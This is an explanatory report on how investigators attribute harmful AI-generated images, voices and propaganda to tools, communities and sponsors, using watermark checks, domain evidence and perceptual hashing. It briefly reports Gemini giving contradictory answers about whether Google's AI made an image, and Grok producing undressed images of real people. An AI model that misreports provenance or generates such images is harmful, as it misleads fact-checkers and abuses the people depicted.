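# Attributing AI misuse incidents to communities, tools and prompting techniques: methods, reliability and record-keeping

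## What an attribution claims, and who can make it

Attribution means finding out where a piece of content came from and who is responsible for it. It is now routine for harmful AI-generated material, such as fake news photographs, cloned voices and sexual images of real people. Generative models produce this material. They are programs that learn from a large collection of pictures, text or sound and then create new material of the same kind. The user steers the model with a prompt, usually a written instruction, sometimes with a photograph attached. Because generation normally starts from random numbers, the same prompt rarely gives the same result twice.

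*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) uses "attribution" only for a methodical process of collecting and assessing evidence, as opposed to blaming somebody without evidence. This joint report of NATO's strategic communications centre and a European centre on hybrid threats is about organised propaganda, where the main thing to establish is who ran the campaign. With AI-generated content, "where did it come from?" can mean at least six things.

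### Six claims about one image

On July 7, 2026, an account on X posted a picture of Mitch McConnell, the senior US senator from Kentucky, apparently on life support in a hospital bed. McConnell had been hospitalized in June after an emergency call and had hardly appeared in public since, so people were ready to believe it. The picture went viral on Reddit and X. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, checked it for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. The results are much more informative about some of the six claims than about others.

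- That AI generated it. The evidence is good: OpenAI's public checking tool found an invisible watermark, the tubes on the gown connect to nothing, the machines in the background are warped, and no credible news outlet had reported the scene.
- Which tool made it. The checker ties the picture to OpenAI, but Payne names no particular product or model version.
- How the user prompted it. Nobody can tell from the picture whether the user typed a description or uploaded a real photograph of McConnell and asked for changes.
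- Where it first appeared. Payne cites the X post as an example of the false claim and does not call it the earliest copy.
- Who made it. The holder of the X account may have generated the picture or may have found it somewhere else.
- Who ordered or spread it. The accounts that shared it are public. Whether anyone commissioned it is not.

Even the claim that AI was involved doesn't establish how much it was used. Full Fact's *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online* points out that a watermark cannot show whether AI generated a whole picture or only changed an existing one. People also wrongly attribute images to AI. Five days after the fake, a photograph of McConnell in a rehabilitation facility came out, and X users declared that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023. McCullough (2026) consulted several forensic experts for *Social media users spread conspiracy theories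 about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, and they found no evidence of AI generation.

Investigators can establish one of the six claims without being able to establish the others. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of an arrested protester, Nekima Levy Armstrong, in which her calm face had been altered to show her crying. It was clear who had published the picture, but not which tool had altered it. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini, which can check for Google's watermark, about the picture. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had manipulated it, but in a third test answered that Google's AI had not made it.

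In the reverse case, a journalist at the newsletter Platformer identified the tool but not the source. A supposed whistleblower, whose post about a food delivery company had fooled much of Reddit, sent the journalist an employee badge as proof of identity. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Gemini's check showed that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the badge. When the journalist asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and deleted the messaging account a few hours later.

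Sometimes a fake image carries a watermark that points to its maker. The Quint examined three viral fakes linking the film director Mira Nair to Jeffrey Epstein and found on them the visible watermark of an account that advertises "high quality AI videos and memes". Google's checker tied all three images to Google AI. This is about as complete as an attribution from public evidence gets, though it identifies only an account, not a person.

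### What counts as the tool

In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images and videos that a man had generated from their photographs. He used an app on his phone, not xAI's chatbot, Grok, or Musk's social network X, WPLN reported. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), xAI licenses its Grok model to such apps and produces the images they request on its own servers. The plaintiffs call the app a "cut-out or middleman" (Fortune, 2026) and claim that licensing to outside developers, some of them overseas, let xAI distance itself from liability (SFist, 2026). If these allegations are right, the material could correctly be attributed to the app, the Grok model or xAI.

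It matters which answer an investigator writes down. The app's operator presumably knows who the customer was, while only the model's developer can retrain the model. Legal powers can also cover one layer but not another. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok, but said the law did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. *Grok Unleashed*, by the research group AI Forensics, describes a similar gap in the European Union: the Digital Services Act is based on the assumption that harmful content comes from users, and the code of practice that xAI signed as a model developer is voluntary.

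With freely downloadable models, an attribution may also have to account for add-on files. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that adjusts an image model, for example to reproduce one person's face. If one layer of the model is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a LoRA keeps those 16 million numbers fixed and adds the product of two thin grids, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together hold only 64,000 numbers. This small size means the file takes little computing power to train and is easy to share. So one person may build the base model, a second may train the LoRA on a victim's photographs, and a third may generate the images.

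Much of the evidence about tools comes from provenance marks, which tools attach to their output on purpose. A mark can be descriptive metadata, a cryptographically signed credential or a watermark hidden in the image itself. The best-known watermark is Google's SynthID. TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that OpenAI has embedded SynthID in its own images since May 2026, so the watermark doesn't by itself show that Google's software made an image. A hurried reader of that headline could conclude that Google's software made the deepfake it refers to, which is the McConnell picture. Tools outside the scheme, including open models, leave no SynthID mark, so the absence of one is weak evidence that an image is real.

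### What counts as the community

"It came from Telegram" is just as ambiguous. The speaker may mean that members of a Telegram group made the image together, that somebody first posted it there, or that the group made it popular. The term "origin community" covers the forum, channel or group where people made the content or first shared it, but not a community that only amplified it.

In the Tennessee case, the plaintiffs say the man generated the images on a phone and then traded them on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega. They do not allege that he made the images on any of those services. The sexual images of Taylor Swift that flooded X in January 2024 had also circulated elsewhere first. An image can also be amplified long after it is made. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project, found that several Taiwanese news outlets ran an AI-generated picture of Nicolás Maduro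 in a prison cell in March 2026, two months after Colombian fact-checkers had debunked it. An investigator who started from the Taiwanese articles would have looked for the picture's origin in the wrong country.

Careful investigators therefore speak of the first known appearance, meaning the earliest copy they have found. An older copy may exist in a private chat or have been on a page that was later deleted. Annie Lab (2025) traced a fake news clip about potholes to a self-described AI content producer, who had posted it on June 13 with a caption naming Google's video model Veo 3. It called that post the earliest instance it had found. Pamment and Smith describe the same difficulty with propaganda, where the originator is hard to separate from the people who amplify and add to the message because it spreads through public debate.

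### Who investigates, and what each can see

Investigators differ so much in the evidence they can access that Pamment and Smith build their matrix of evidence types around this difference, with open, proprietary and classified sources on one side. For AI-generated content, the most important proprietary source is the company that runs the tool. Its logs can link an account to a prompt and the resulting image, the only combination that can show both how the image was made and who made it. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026), xAI stated in a lawsuit against a Grok user that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. It also stated that it had sent 73,604 reports that year to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures come from a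 company under heavy legal pressure. Plaintiffs in another suit allege that it reported too little, in a case where a Wyoming woman's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Logs also exist only where the company runs the model, so someone who generates images at home with a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer.

Social media platforms hold the data on who uploaded what, when and from which internet address. They see little of what happens on other services, and they seldom publish their evidence. Research firms work mostly from public posts and often adopt a platform's conclusion without seeing the data behind it, which makes theirs an inherited attribution. Of the 59 reports on influence operations that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made their own attribution and 26 cited someone else's.

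Journalists and fact-checkers have the public copies and the public checking tools, and they can question people, which is how Platformer discredited its source. They rely heavily on watermarks. Snopes, one of the oldest fact-checking sites, uses SynthID in nearly all its stories on fake images because it is convenient, but advises against relying on it alone.

Police can seize devices and seek a company's records by legal order, so in principle they can trace an incident further than anyone else outside the companies. Their success depends on how the company responds and whether the suspect is in another country. In several cases, British investigations of Grok-generated images failed to identify or prosecute suspects, even though the tool was known from the start. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) lists the obstacles as anonymous users, difficulty in getting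 information from X, and suspects overseas. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, but they reserve this for threats to national security and rarely publish what they find.

Incident databases come last in this chain and contain only what others have made public. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states at the outset that the database, a public archive of harms involving AI, records allegations without ruling on them. The database's editors distinguish the developer of a system from the deployer, who used it in the event, and either can be missing. One record lists Google's Gemini as the tool and "Unidentified social media users" among the deployers. Another lists the police department of Spokane, Washington, as the deployer and describes the tool only as "synthetic image generation technology".

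The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports. Its entry on the crying protester, *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Image, Sparking Misinformation Controversy* (2026), presents the use of AI as fact in the title but describes the alteration in the text as "possibly AI-generated or AI-assisted". Anyone who counts incidents by their titles will count this one as an established use of AI.

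### What attribution is for

How much proof an attribution needs depends on how it will be used, and removing content requires the least. One example is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which in this field mostly means AI-generated sexual images of real people who never agreed to them. A platform that receives a complaint has to establish that the image shows the person and that the person did not consent, but it does not need to identify the tool, the prompt or the maker. A fairly low threshold makes sense because the platform can easily reverse a wrongful removal but cannot easily undo the effects of a wrongful delay.

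To repair a tool's safeguards, engineers need different facts, namely which model was misused and by what method. After users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users in January 2026, as Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reported. xAI did not need to identify any user to do this. Engineers can also test a suspected prompting technique by trying it, so they can start from a plausible lead. Blaming the wrong model still does harm, because it leaves the real weakness unfixed.

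A criminal conviction requires an identified person, the act specified in the offence and, in Britain and the United States, proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the UK, it has been unlawful to create such images or request their creation since February 6, 2026, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). Evidence that a suspect posted an image does not by itself prove that the suspect created or requested it. Civil claims generally require only that the allegation be more likely true than not, and they can target the company rather than the users. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026, alleging that it misled consumers about the safety of its products. To prove this, the states have to link the images to Grok and show what the company did, but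 they can leave most of the individual users unnamed.

Governments also attribute influence operations to justify sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats. For these purposes, it matters most who ordered the operation. The evidence doesn't have to be tested in a criminal court, and much of it stays secret. Pamment and Smith describe the decision to name a culprit as ultimately political and say that unrelated matters can influence it. A private researcher who names the same culprit has to consider libel law.

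Statistics can be reliable despite mistakes in single cases, as long as the mistakes are not all in the same direction. Mistakes in identifying AI tools probably are, since a product that watermarks its output is easier to name than one that does not. The AI Incident Database, which requires only one adequate source for an entry, added 148 incident records (numbers 1471 to 1618) between May and July 2026. Police figures are cruder. To count crimes involving Grok, Avon and Somerset Police searched for the word in the summary and method fields of their crime records. North Yorkshire Police did the same for August 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found none, which means only that no officer had typed "grok" in those fields. The force warned against comparing its answer with those of other forces.

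## How influence operations are attributed, and what carries over

The most developed methods for finding out who is behind online content come from the study of influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway an audience, often by deception. Researchers first borrowed ideas from cybersecurity, where analysts recognise hacking groups largely by technical traces, such as the tools they use to break in. Pamment and Smith argue that influence operations need a different approach because they take place in public debate, where joining in is legal, and usually exploit grievances that real people already have. In 2018, for example, Facebook removed a group that a hostile actor had set up to inspire a demonstration, after hundreds of genuine protesters had signed up. Pamment and Smith's 2022 framework therefore gives considerable weight to how accounts behave and what they post.

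### The evidence matrix

The framework sorts evidence by type and by source. Technical evidence consists of digital traces, such as domain registrations and internet addresses, and of financial ties. Behavioural evidence concerns the way people run accounts and spread messages. Contextual evidence covers the content itself and the political situation around it, including the question of who benefits. Each type can come from open sources, which anybody can consult, from a company's proprietary data or from classified intelligence. Pamment and Smith add a legal and ethical assessment, which helps an organisation decide whether to publish an attribution and how to word it. This makes twelve cells, with one example for each here:

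| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual | Legal and ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Registered owner of a website | Accounts that post the same text minutes apart | A story that matches a government's own messaging | Risk of a libel suit |
| Proprietary | Internet addresses from which users created accounts | Activity in private groups | Resemblance to networks the platform removed earlier | Duty to protect users' personal data |
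| Classified | Platform data obtained by warrant | Intercepted messages between organisers | Secret assessment of a government's aims | Risk of exposing an intelligence source |

An investigator rates the evidence in each cell of the matrix as high, medium or low and marks the cells that are empty. In one of Pamment and Smith's scenarios, a closed social media group mixes vaccine disinformation with sound health advice, so a journalist joins it under a false name. Several of the accounts lead to a web domain that belongs to a public relations company, and the company reveals a relevant contract on its website. Pamment and Smith rate the domain evidence high and the evidence from posts and accounts medium. The classified row stays empty, and the legal column has a note that the false name may break the platform's rules. An organisation can also use a completed matrix to disclose what kind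 of evidence it has without releasing the evidence.

The matrix does not show how reliable each type of evidence usually is. Of the 59 reports in Pamment and Smith's review, 95% analysed narratives or the geopolitical context, while only 15% examined who owned a website. Yet Pamment and Smith consider this contextual evidence the hardest to study, because interpreting content is subjective and an operation can imitate someone else's style and interests. Researchers probably use it so often because it is the easiest to get.

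Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) reduces the matrix to six cells. It leaves out classified sources and the legal column, and Microsoft expected to base most of its attributions on public data alone and to draw on its own records occasionally. The company warns that several countries often have the same priorities and that some have run "false flag" campaigns in another's name, which limits what an analyst can infer from motive. Palmertz's *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (2025) reports that the framework has also informed the methods of the security company Recorded Future and the EU's diplomatic service. This wide adoption gives investigators a common vocabulary, but it does not show that their attributions are correct.

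Microsoft left the legal column out of the matrix. That column contains no evidence about the culprit, but the considerations in it determine which attributions the public hears about. Hedling and Ördén (2025), in *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution*, argue that research borrowing from cyber deterrence overlooks the politics of attribution. Pamment and Smith give an example from April 2020, when the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation under pressure from Beijing, although the report only summarised existing research. A platform may likewise worry about losing access to a market. Outsiders can therefore infer little about the strength of the evidence when nobody has publicly blamed a government for a campaign.

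### RT's replacement sites and fondfbr.ru

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tested the framework on Russian operations, using mostly open sources. NATO's strategic communications centre and its Ukrainian counterpart published it in January 2026. The test was limited because two of the authors had devised the framework and investigators already believed that all the cases were Russian. It therefore cannot show how often the method would wrongly attribute an operation to Russia, but the cases do show what separates strong technical evidence from weak.

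The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and websites with RT's content soon appeared under new names. Balint, Wildon and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union*, set out to establish which of them belonged to RT and its sister organisation. They started from a list of known domains and looked for four kinds of link:

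- An official RT account had promoted the new address. RT's Spanish Twitter account, for instance, shared actualidad-rt.com.
- The new domain used the same name server as RT. A name server is a machine that translates a web address into the numeric address of the computer hosting the site, and one of RT's was ns1.rttv.ru.
- The new domain led to the same numeric address as a known one.
- Both sites contained the same Google Analytics ID, a code that sends a site's visitor statistics to a particular Google account.

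Balint and colleagues accepted a domain only if they confirmed at least two of these links. Any one of them could mislead. Someone who copies whole pages from RT may copy the analytics code along with the text, and anyone can point a new domain at another organisation's numeric address. Using another organisation's name server is harder, because it normally answers only for domains that its operator has set up. An unrelated site is unlikely to share both the analytics ID and the name server, so the two together are strong evidence of common control.

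The search produced 131 domains in English, Russian or another European language, of which 86 worked and 69 were news sites. The researchers also found mirror sites that looked identical to RT's but lacked the technical links, and they rightly did not attribute these to RT. A mirror site's content shows where the articles came from, but a sympathiser or somebody hoping for advertising revenue could have copied them.

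Smith and colleagues also report that more than 85% of the visits in this case came from EU countries. This helps show that the new sites got around the ban, but it has little bearing on who ran them.

The evidence about fondfbr.ru is much weaker. This is the website of a Russian organisation that calls itself the Foundation to Battle Injustice in English, and it was the origin of a fabricated story that Ukrainian authorities had forcibly deported children to Spain. Smith and colleagues examined the domain's technical records and found the following:

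- The registry gives the owner only as "Private Person".
- The owner registered the domain through REG.RU, a large Russian registrar with cheap and anonymous registration.
- The site shares its numeric address with about 1,700 others.
- Its security certificates come from Let's Encrypt, a free service that does not check identities, and it receives a new one about every 90 days.

Cheap hosting puts many small websites on the same address as hundreds of unrelated sites, but Smith and colleagues interpret the shared address as a sign of infrastructure for coordinated operations. They also interpret the certificates as a sign of operational security, although Let's Encrypt's certificates were valid for 90 days, so every site that used them had to renew them at about this pace. The summary of evidence has two entries for the certificates, one of which cites the routine renewals as suggesting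 "deliberate obfuscation".

Evidence is informative to the extent that it is more common on guilty sites than on innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of propaganda sites and 60% of innocent small sites use free certificates. An investigator who thinks there is a 50% chance that a site is propaganda should raise that only to 57% on finding a free certificate. If half of RT's replacement sites had RT's analytics ID and only one unrelated site in a thousand did, finding the ID could raise the investigator's estimate that a site belongs to RT from 50% to 99.8%.

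Smith and colleagues acknowledge that each of these features occurs on harmless sites, but argue that together they raise confidence. That would be true if each feature were informative and largely independent of the others. These probably aren't independent, since basic hosting packages often include both the shared address and the automatic certificate. Palmertz calls drawing strong conclusions from weak signals "overattribution" and lists it among the recurring errors of attribution teams.

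In this case the conclusion is probably right anyway, because of who reportedly created the foundation rather than because of the certificates. A Russian newspaper reported in 2021 that its creator was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, who had also founded the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm. Smith and colleagues list this affiliation as one entry among several, although it provides nearly all the support for the conclusion.

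Behavioural evidence varies just as much. In another operation, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments on the pages of large Ukrainian news outlets. The wording matched templates from the Telegram channel Digital Army of Russia, which gives its followers texts to post. Few people would write the same sentences by accident, so the match is good evidence that the comments came from the channel's campaign. It is weaker evidence of whether the accounts belonged to employees, volunteers or bots.

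Investigators can also use the order of publication to check a cited source. At least 17 outlets linked to the Kremlin carried a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. The state news agency RIA Novosti cited the Telegram channel of the propagandist Andrey Marochko, but another state agency, TASS, had published the story before it appeared there. Either TASS got the story from Marochko by another route or the channel was not the source. In both cases, an investigator who accepted the citation would have named the wrong origin.

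### Inherited attributions

Most published attributions of influence operations depend on evidence that their authors never saw. Pamment and Smith collected 88 reports from 2017 to 2020 and kept the 59 that examined specific operations in detail. Of these, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, 10 added evidence to someone else's, and 4 made none. Thus 36 of the 59 depended at least partly on another body's conclusion, often a social media platform's.

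Attribution usually begins when a platform finds a network of accounts that appear to belong together, based on data such as the internet addresses behind them. Before removing the accounts, the platform alerts a small group of trusted researchers and often suggests public examples to examine. The researchers describe the posts and the political background, and publish their report when the platform announces the removal. Only the platform has examined the technical data, and the researchers began with its conclusion. Readers who see both organisations blame the same culprit on the same day may therefore mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

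Researchers rarely tell their readers about this problem. The research company Graphika did so in one report, writing that it could not verify a platform's claim that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Only ten of the 59 reports stated a confidence level, which was high in eight and medium in two. The others that made an attribution presented it as fact, even in some cases where the researchers admitted they could not check it.

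Graphika, Stanford's Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's forensic lab, which all have access to platforms, produced about half of the sample. They depend on the platforms for advance notice, and Pamment and Smith think this makes researchers reluctant to contradict the platforms. Outsiders can hardly investigate a case themselves, because the accounts are gone by the time they hear of it.

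Inheriting an attribution can be reasonable, because the platform may have the best evidence and a researcher without it would do worse alone. But five reports that repeat one platform's claim are still one attribution, no more likely to be true than the original, and they repeat any errors and omissions the platform made. The choice of cases also carries over. Of the reports, 49% named actors in Russia as the culprits and 12% named actors in Iran. Pamment and Smith explain this partly by researchers' familiarity with these countries' methods and the precedents for naming them.

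### How precise an attribution is

"Russia did it" can mean several things. Smith and colleagues distinguish attributions by how far they get:

- Territory: the people behind the operation were in a certain country.
- Organisation: they had ties to a certain body, such as a company or an army, but it is unclear whether they acted on government policy.
- Sponsor: the organisation acted for a government, as a procurement contract might show.

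The most complete attribution also names the individuals who did the work and the authority they worked under. Each step requires different evidence, and good evidence for one does not count towards the next. A platform can often establish the country from its own records, but it rarely sees contracts or bank transfers.

Statistics on removed networks reflect this limit. In a database of 520 announcements by large platforms, about two thirds named an actor, according to Pamment and Smith. Public relations and marketing companies were the largest category of named actors, at about 21%, while governments made up only 7%. Many of the companies were probably working for clients the platforms could not identify.

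Pamment and Smith object to undefined phrases like "Kremlin-backed", which readers can take to mean anything from approval to direct command. The distinction matters for the Internet Research Agency, which the Russian government did not own but which probably acted on its behalf. This arrangement allowed President Putin to distance himself from the agency's work.

Smith and colleagues propose more exact terms, taken from the ten-stage spectrum of state responsibility that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks in 2012. At one end, a government prohibits attacks from its territory and helps to stop them, or wants to stop them but lacks the means. Further along, it ignores, encourages, shapes or coordinates attacks by others. At the far end, it orders attacks or carries them out with its own staff. Another stage covers officials who act without their government's approval.

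The lowest stages don't suit propaganda very well, because a democracy cannot prohibit most misleading speech. At the higher stages, similar messaging is no longer enough evidence. To call an operation state-encouraged, an analyst might point to officials who repeat its claims. An operation is state-coordinated if the government gave outsiders help such as technical assistance, and private parties hold much of the evidence for that.

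Smith and colleagues had trouble keeping to these distinctions. They judged with high confidence that a campaign from the second half of 2023, which accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption, was "state-shaped to state-coordinated". But they list the lack of payment records and contracts as a gap, so the "state-coordinated" end of that range is mostly an inference from behaviour and messaging. Some of the contextual evidence is also circular, because the analysts selected the incidents partly for their agreement with Kremlin propaganda, and the assessment then counts that agreement as evidence of Russian involvement.

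### Confidence and likelihood

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. A claim can rate high on one and not the other. If police find a generated image of a classmate on a tablet that two brothers share, the tablet's records might prove that one of them made it but not which one. Each brother is then 50% likely to be the maker, and the police can have high confidence in that figure. If an anonymous tipster names a forum as the source of an image, an investigator might think the claim 80% likely because such tips have usually been right. Confidence would still be low, since a single new fact could overturn the judgement.

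Microsoft's three confidence levels describe the evidence behind a judgement. High confidence generally means high-quality information, moderate confidence means plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means questionable or fragmentary information. Microsoft adds that even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. The British government's probability yardstick measures likelihood instead, with "unlikely" for 25–35% and "highly likely" for 80–90%.

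Investigators also use checklists. In a template by the research group EU DisinfoLab (2026), certainty that an incident belongs to a foreign manipulation campaign is medium if the incident meets most of a list of conditions and high if it meets them all. Low certainty means there is no evidence to prove the link, so the label could apply both to an incident nobody has looked into and to one investigators have examined thoroughly and found to be innocent.

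Smith and colleagues try to reconcile the various scales in a table that sets five of them against a single range from 0 to 100. They write that this would allow people to use the scales interchangeably. It doesn't, mainly because the table mixes likelihood with confidence. In the lowest band, from 0 to 19, "almost certainly not true" is in the same row as "very low confidence", but a claim with very poor evidence behind it may well be true.

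The same row contains "cannot be judged", from the Admiralty scale, a military system for grading information. A database could therefore record an investigator who writes "we cannot tell whether this image came from Telegram" as saying that it almost certainly did not. Software for STIX, a common format for exchanging data on security threats, avoids this mistake. It converts the other Admiralty grades into numbers from 10 to 90 but gives no number when the truth cannot be judged, according to the security company dogesec.

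Converting a top confidence rating from one scale to another can falsely imply that other sources have confirmed the information. STIX has a confidence field that runs from 0 to 100, and a proposal on the mailing list of OASIS, which maintains the format, defined it as the producer's confidence that its data are correct. A participant in *MISP Taxonomies*, a discussion on the same list, pointed out that one program could store "high" as 100 and another could then display 100 as the best Admiralty grade, which means that other sources have confirmed the information.

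The table is also inconsistent with the text around it. Smith and colleagues write that Microsoft's model and the 2025 update of the Pamment and Smith framework each have three levels (low, medium and high). The table gives both of them five, from very low to very high, although Microsoft defined only three. The final verdict on the corruption campaign is "High (≥80%)", but in the table "high" runs from 60 to 79, and 80 or more is "very high". Readers cannot tell from the table which level was meant, or whether the 80% describes the probability of Russian involvement or the quality of the evidence. It is presumably the probability, since Smith and colleagues refer elsewhere to a likelihood above 80%.

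Their advice on reporting is better than their table. They recommend stating the level of confidence, the types of evidence and the main gaps for every major claim. They also note that confidence can vary within one case, because it is much easier to link a government to its official account than to the anonymous accounts that repeat the message. An investigator who follows this advice doesn't need to convert one scale into another.

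### Applying this to AI misuse

The matrix is easy to adapt to record who has which evidence. For the fake picture of Mitch McConnell, the watermark is technical evidence from an open source, because anyone could run OpenAI's checking tool. OpenAI's logs of accounts and prompts, if it kept them, would be proprietary. Their cell is empty in the public version of the case, which explains why nobody has named the person who made the picture. Even the watermark result is partly inherited, since the fact-checker has to trust a detector whose workings only the companies can inspect. The same caution applies to AI companies' reports on misuse of their models, because outsiders seldom have the logs to check them.

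The levels of precision in attributing influence operations also have close counterparts in AI misuse cases. An investigator may know only that an image came from one company's models, or may know the product, the account or the person behind the account. Saying that an image "came from 4chan" is like attributing an operation to a territory, because both locate the activity without identifying anyone. Balint and colleagues count a connection only when it is supported by two kinds of link, which is a sensible precaution when connecting an image to a forum.

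Investigators can also group incidents by method without naming a culprit. The French agency Viginum does this for propaganda by describing each actor's recurring tools, platforms and tactics. Analysts have applied this approach to "Doppelganger", a popular label for many pro-Kremlin activities. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project against disinformation, they found that the label covered operations that work in different ways, with some imitating real newspapers and others inventing new ones. Labels for AI misuse could mislead in the same way if they group together everyone who uses the same app.

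Behavioural evidence is much harder to gather. In Pamment and Smith's review, 59% of the reports examined social media accounts, including details such as creation dates and profiles, 48% studied what accounts posted, and 44% studied how they were connected. These methods all require accounts that last. On an anonymous imageboard, people post without registering, so there is usually no profile, no list of contacts and no reliable way to tell whether two posts have the same author. That leaves the posts, their times and any internet addresses the board's operator keeps.

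Contextual evidence also loses much of its value. Pamment and Smith define an influence operation as something that one or more actors have planned and that serves somebody's interests. If a campaign attacks Ukraine's government at moments that suit Moscow, asking who benefits leaves far fewer suspects. The same question helps little with a sexual image of a schoolgirl or a joke about a senator's health. The maker may have wanted attention, money or revenge, or may have had no plan beyond seeing whether the tool would do it, and thousands of people could have had the same motive. There may be no sponsor, in which case the spectrum of state responsibility doesn't apply. Some makers do work for a government or a paying client, and the framework can be applied to them largely unchanged. But an investigator needs evidence of such a relationship before looking for a strategy, because almost any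 set of posts will seem to serve somebody's interests.

AI has weakened some of the traditional clues as well. About a quarter of the reports in the review used linguistic analysis, which includes looking for mistakes that suggest a writer's mother tongue. A language model can write fluent text for anyone, so good English now provides little evidence about the author. Palmertz adds that generative AI lets operators produce far more content far faster, while platforms have restricted analysts' access to data.

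Knowing which image generator someone used does little to identify them, because millions of people use the same few. A hacking group, by contrast, may use software that few others have, which Smith and colleagues compare to a painter's recognisable brushstrokes. A watermark that identifies a generator is good evidence of the tool, but even weaker evidence of the person than an internet address shared with 1,700 websites. A custom add-on file can be stronger evidence. If a LoRA trained on one victim's photographs has never left a small group, an image made with it probably came from that group. Once somebody uploads the file to a public site, anyone who downloads it could have made the image.

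## Tracing content to the community where it first appeared

To trace an image to a community, an investigator saves the known copies, searches for others, sorts them by time, and looks for signs that people made the image where the earliest copy appeared. This last step is needed because the earliest known copy may be a repost. Most published work of this kind covers still images on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A 4chan user starts a discussion, called a thread, by posting an image, and others reply with text or images.

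### Saving copies

4chan deletes its threads automatically, so an investigator who finds a live thread should save it at once. When *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) studied the spread of images from 4chan's politics board, /pol/, threads there disappeared after a week, and the researchers had to use a public archive. A useful record contains the web address, the post number, the time of posting with its time zone, the surrounding text and the time of capture. Any view count should also be dated. When EBU Spotlight, which publishes fact-checks by European broadcasters, examined a post that passed off a Swedish skier as a princess, it linked to an archived copy and gave the number of views as of February 16, 2026, eight days after the post went up.

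Saving sexual images of real people creates further copies of the abuse, and if the person is a minor, possessing the image is a crime in many countries. One solution is to study posts without viewing or storing their images. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, which analysed 282,154 posts from another 4chan board, /b/. They used each page's code to check whether a post had an image and inferred the content from the text. But this method cannot show whether two posts contain the same picture. Zannettou and colleagues deleted their images to save disk space, but first they calculated a short fingerprint of each one. Fingerprints would let an investigator compare abusive images without keeping them.

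### Finding near-duplicates

A reverse image search is the usual start. The investigator uploads a picture, and a search engine returns web pages with similar ones. It covers only pages that the engine has indexed, which leaves out private groups and most deleted threads. To search a collection of saved posts, investigators use perceptual hashing, which turns each image into a short code in such a way that similar images get similar codes. A common version, pHash, works as follows:

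1. The software shrinks the image to a small grey square, typically 32 by 32 pixels.
2. It describes the square as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail.
3. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and writes a 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

A half-size copy of a picture gets almost the same code as the original because the software first shrinks both to the same small square. Saving a picture at lower quality mostly damages the fine detail, which the code leaves out. Raising the contrast multiplies the strength of every pattern by the same factor, so the same patterns remain above the median. An ordinary cryptographic hash, by contrast, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it is useless for finding altered copies but good for proving that nobody has tampered with a saved file.

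To compare two images, the software counts the positions in which their codes differ. Unrelated images differ by chance in about 32 of the 64 positions on average. Zannettou and colleagues treated two images as a match if their codes differed in 8 positions or fewer. When they checked 200 groups of matched images by hand, false matches were below 3% with a limit of 6 or 8 but common with a limit of 10.

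Even a strict limit can group images that are not copies of each other. The researchers print the codes of three variants of a cartoon frog that their software grouped together. The first two codes differ in 6 positions, but the third differs from each of them in 12. This happens because the software links images in chains, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three end up in the same group. This suits the study of memes, which people constantly redraw. But an investigator who wants to know whether a particular picture appeared in a particular thread should compare the picture's file directly with the one from the thread.

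Perceptual hashing can also miss copies, since mirroring, rotating or heavily cropping a picture greatly changes its code. Two pictures generated from the same prompt usually have quite different codes because their compositions differ, so a close match is evidence that two pictures are the same image and not just the same kind of image.

The search may also turn up the original of an altered photograph. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 15,902 AI-generated sexual images on 4chan's Adult Requests board. A classifier labelled 2,363 of these as real photographs in which software had replaced only the clothed parts. An investigator who finds the original photograph and the date it went online can infer that the fake is probably no older than that, unless the maker had a private copy.

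### From the earliest copy to the place of making

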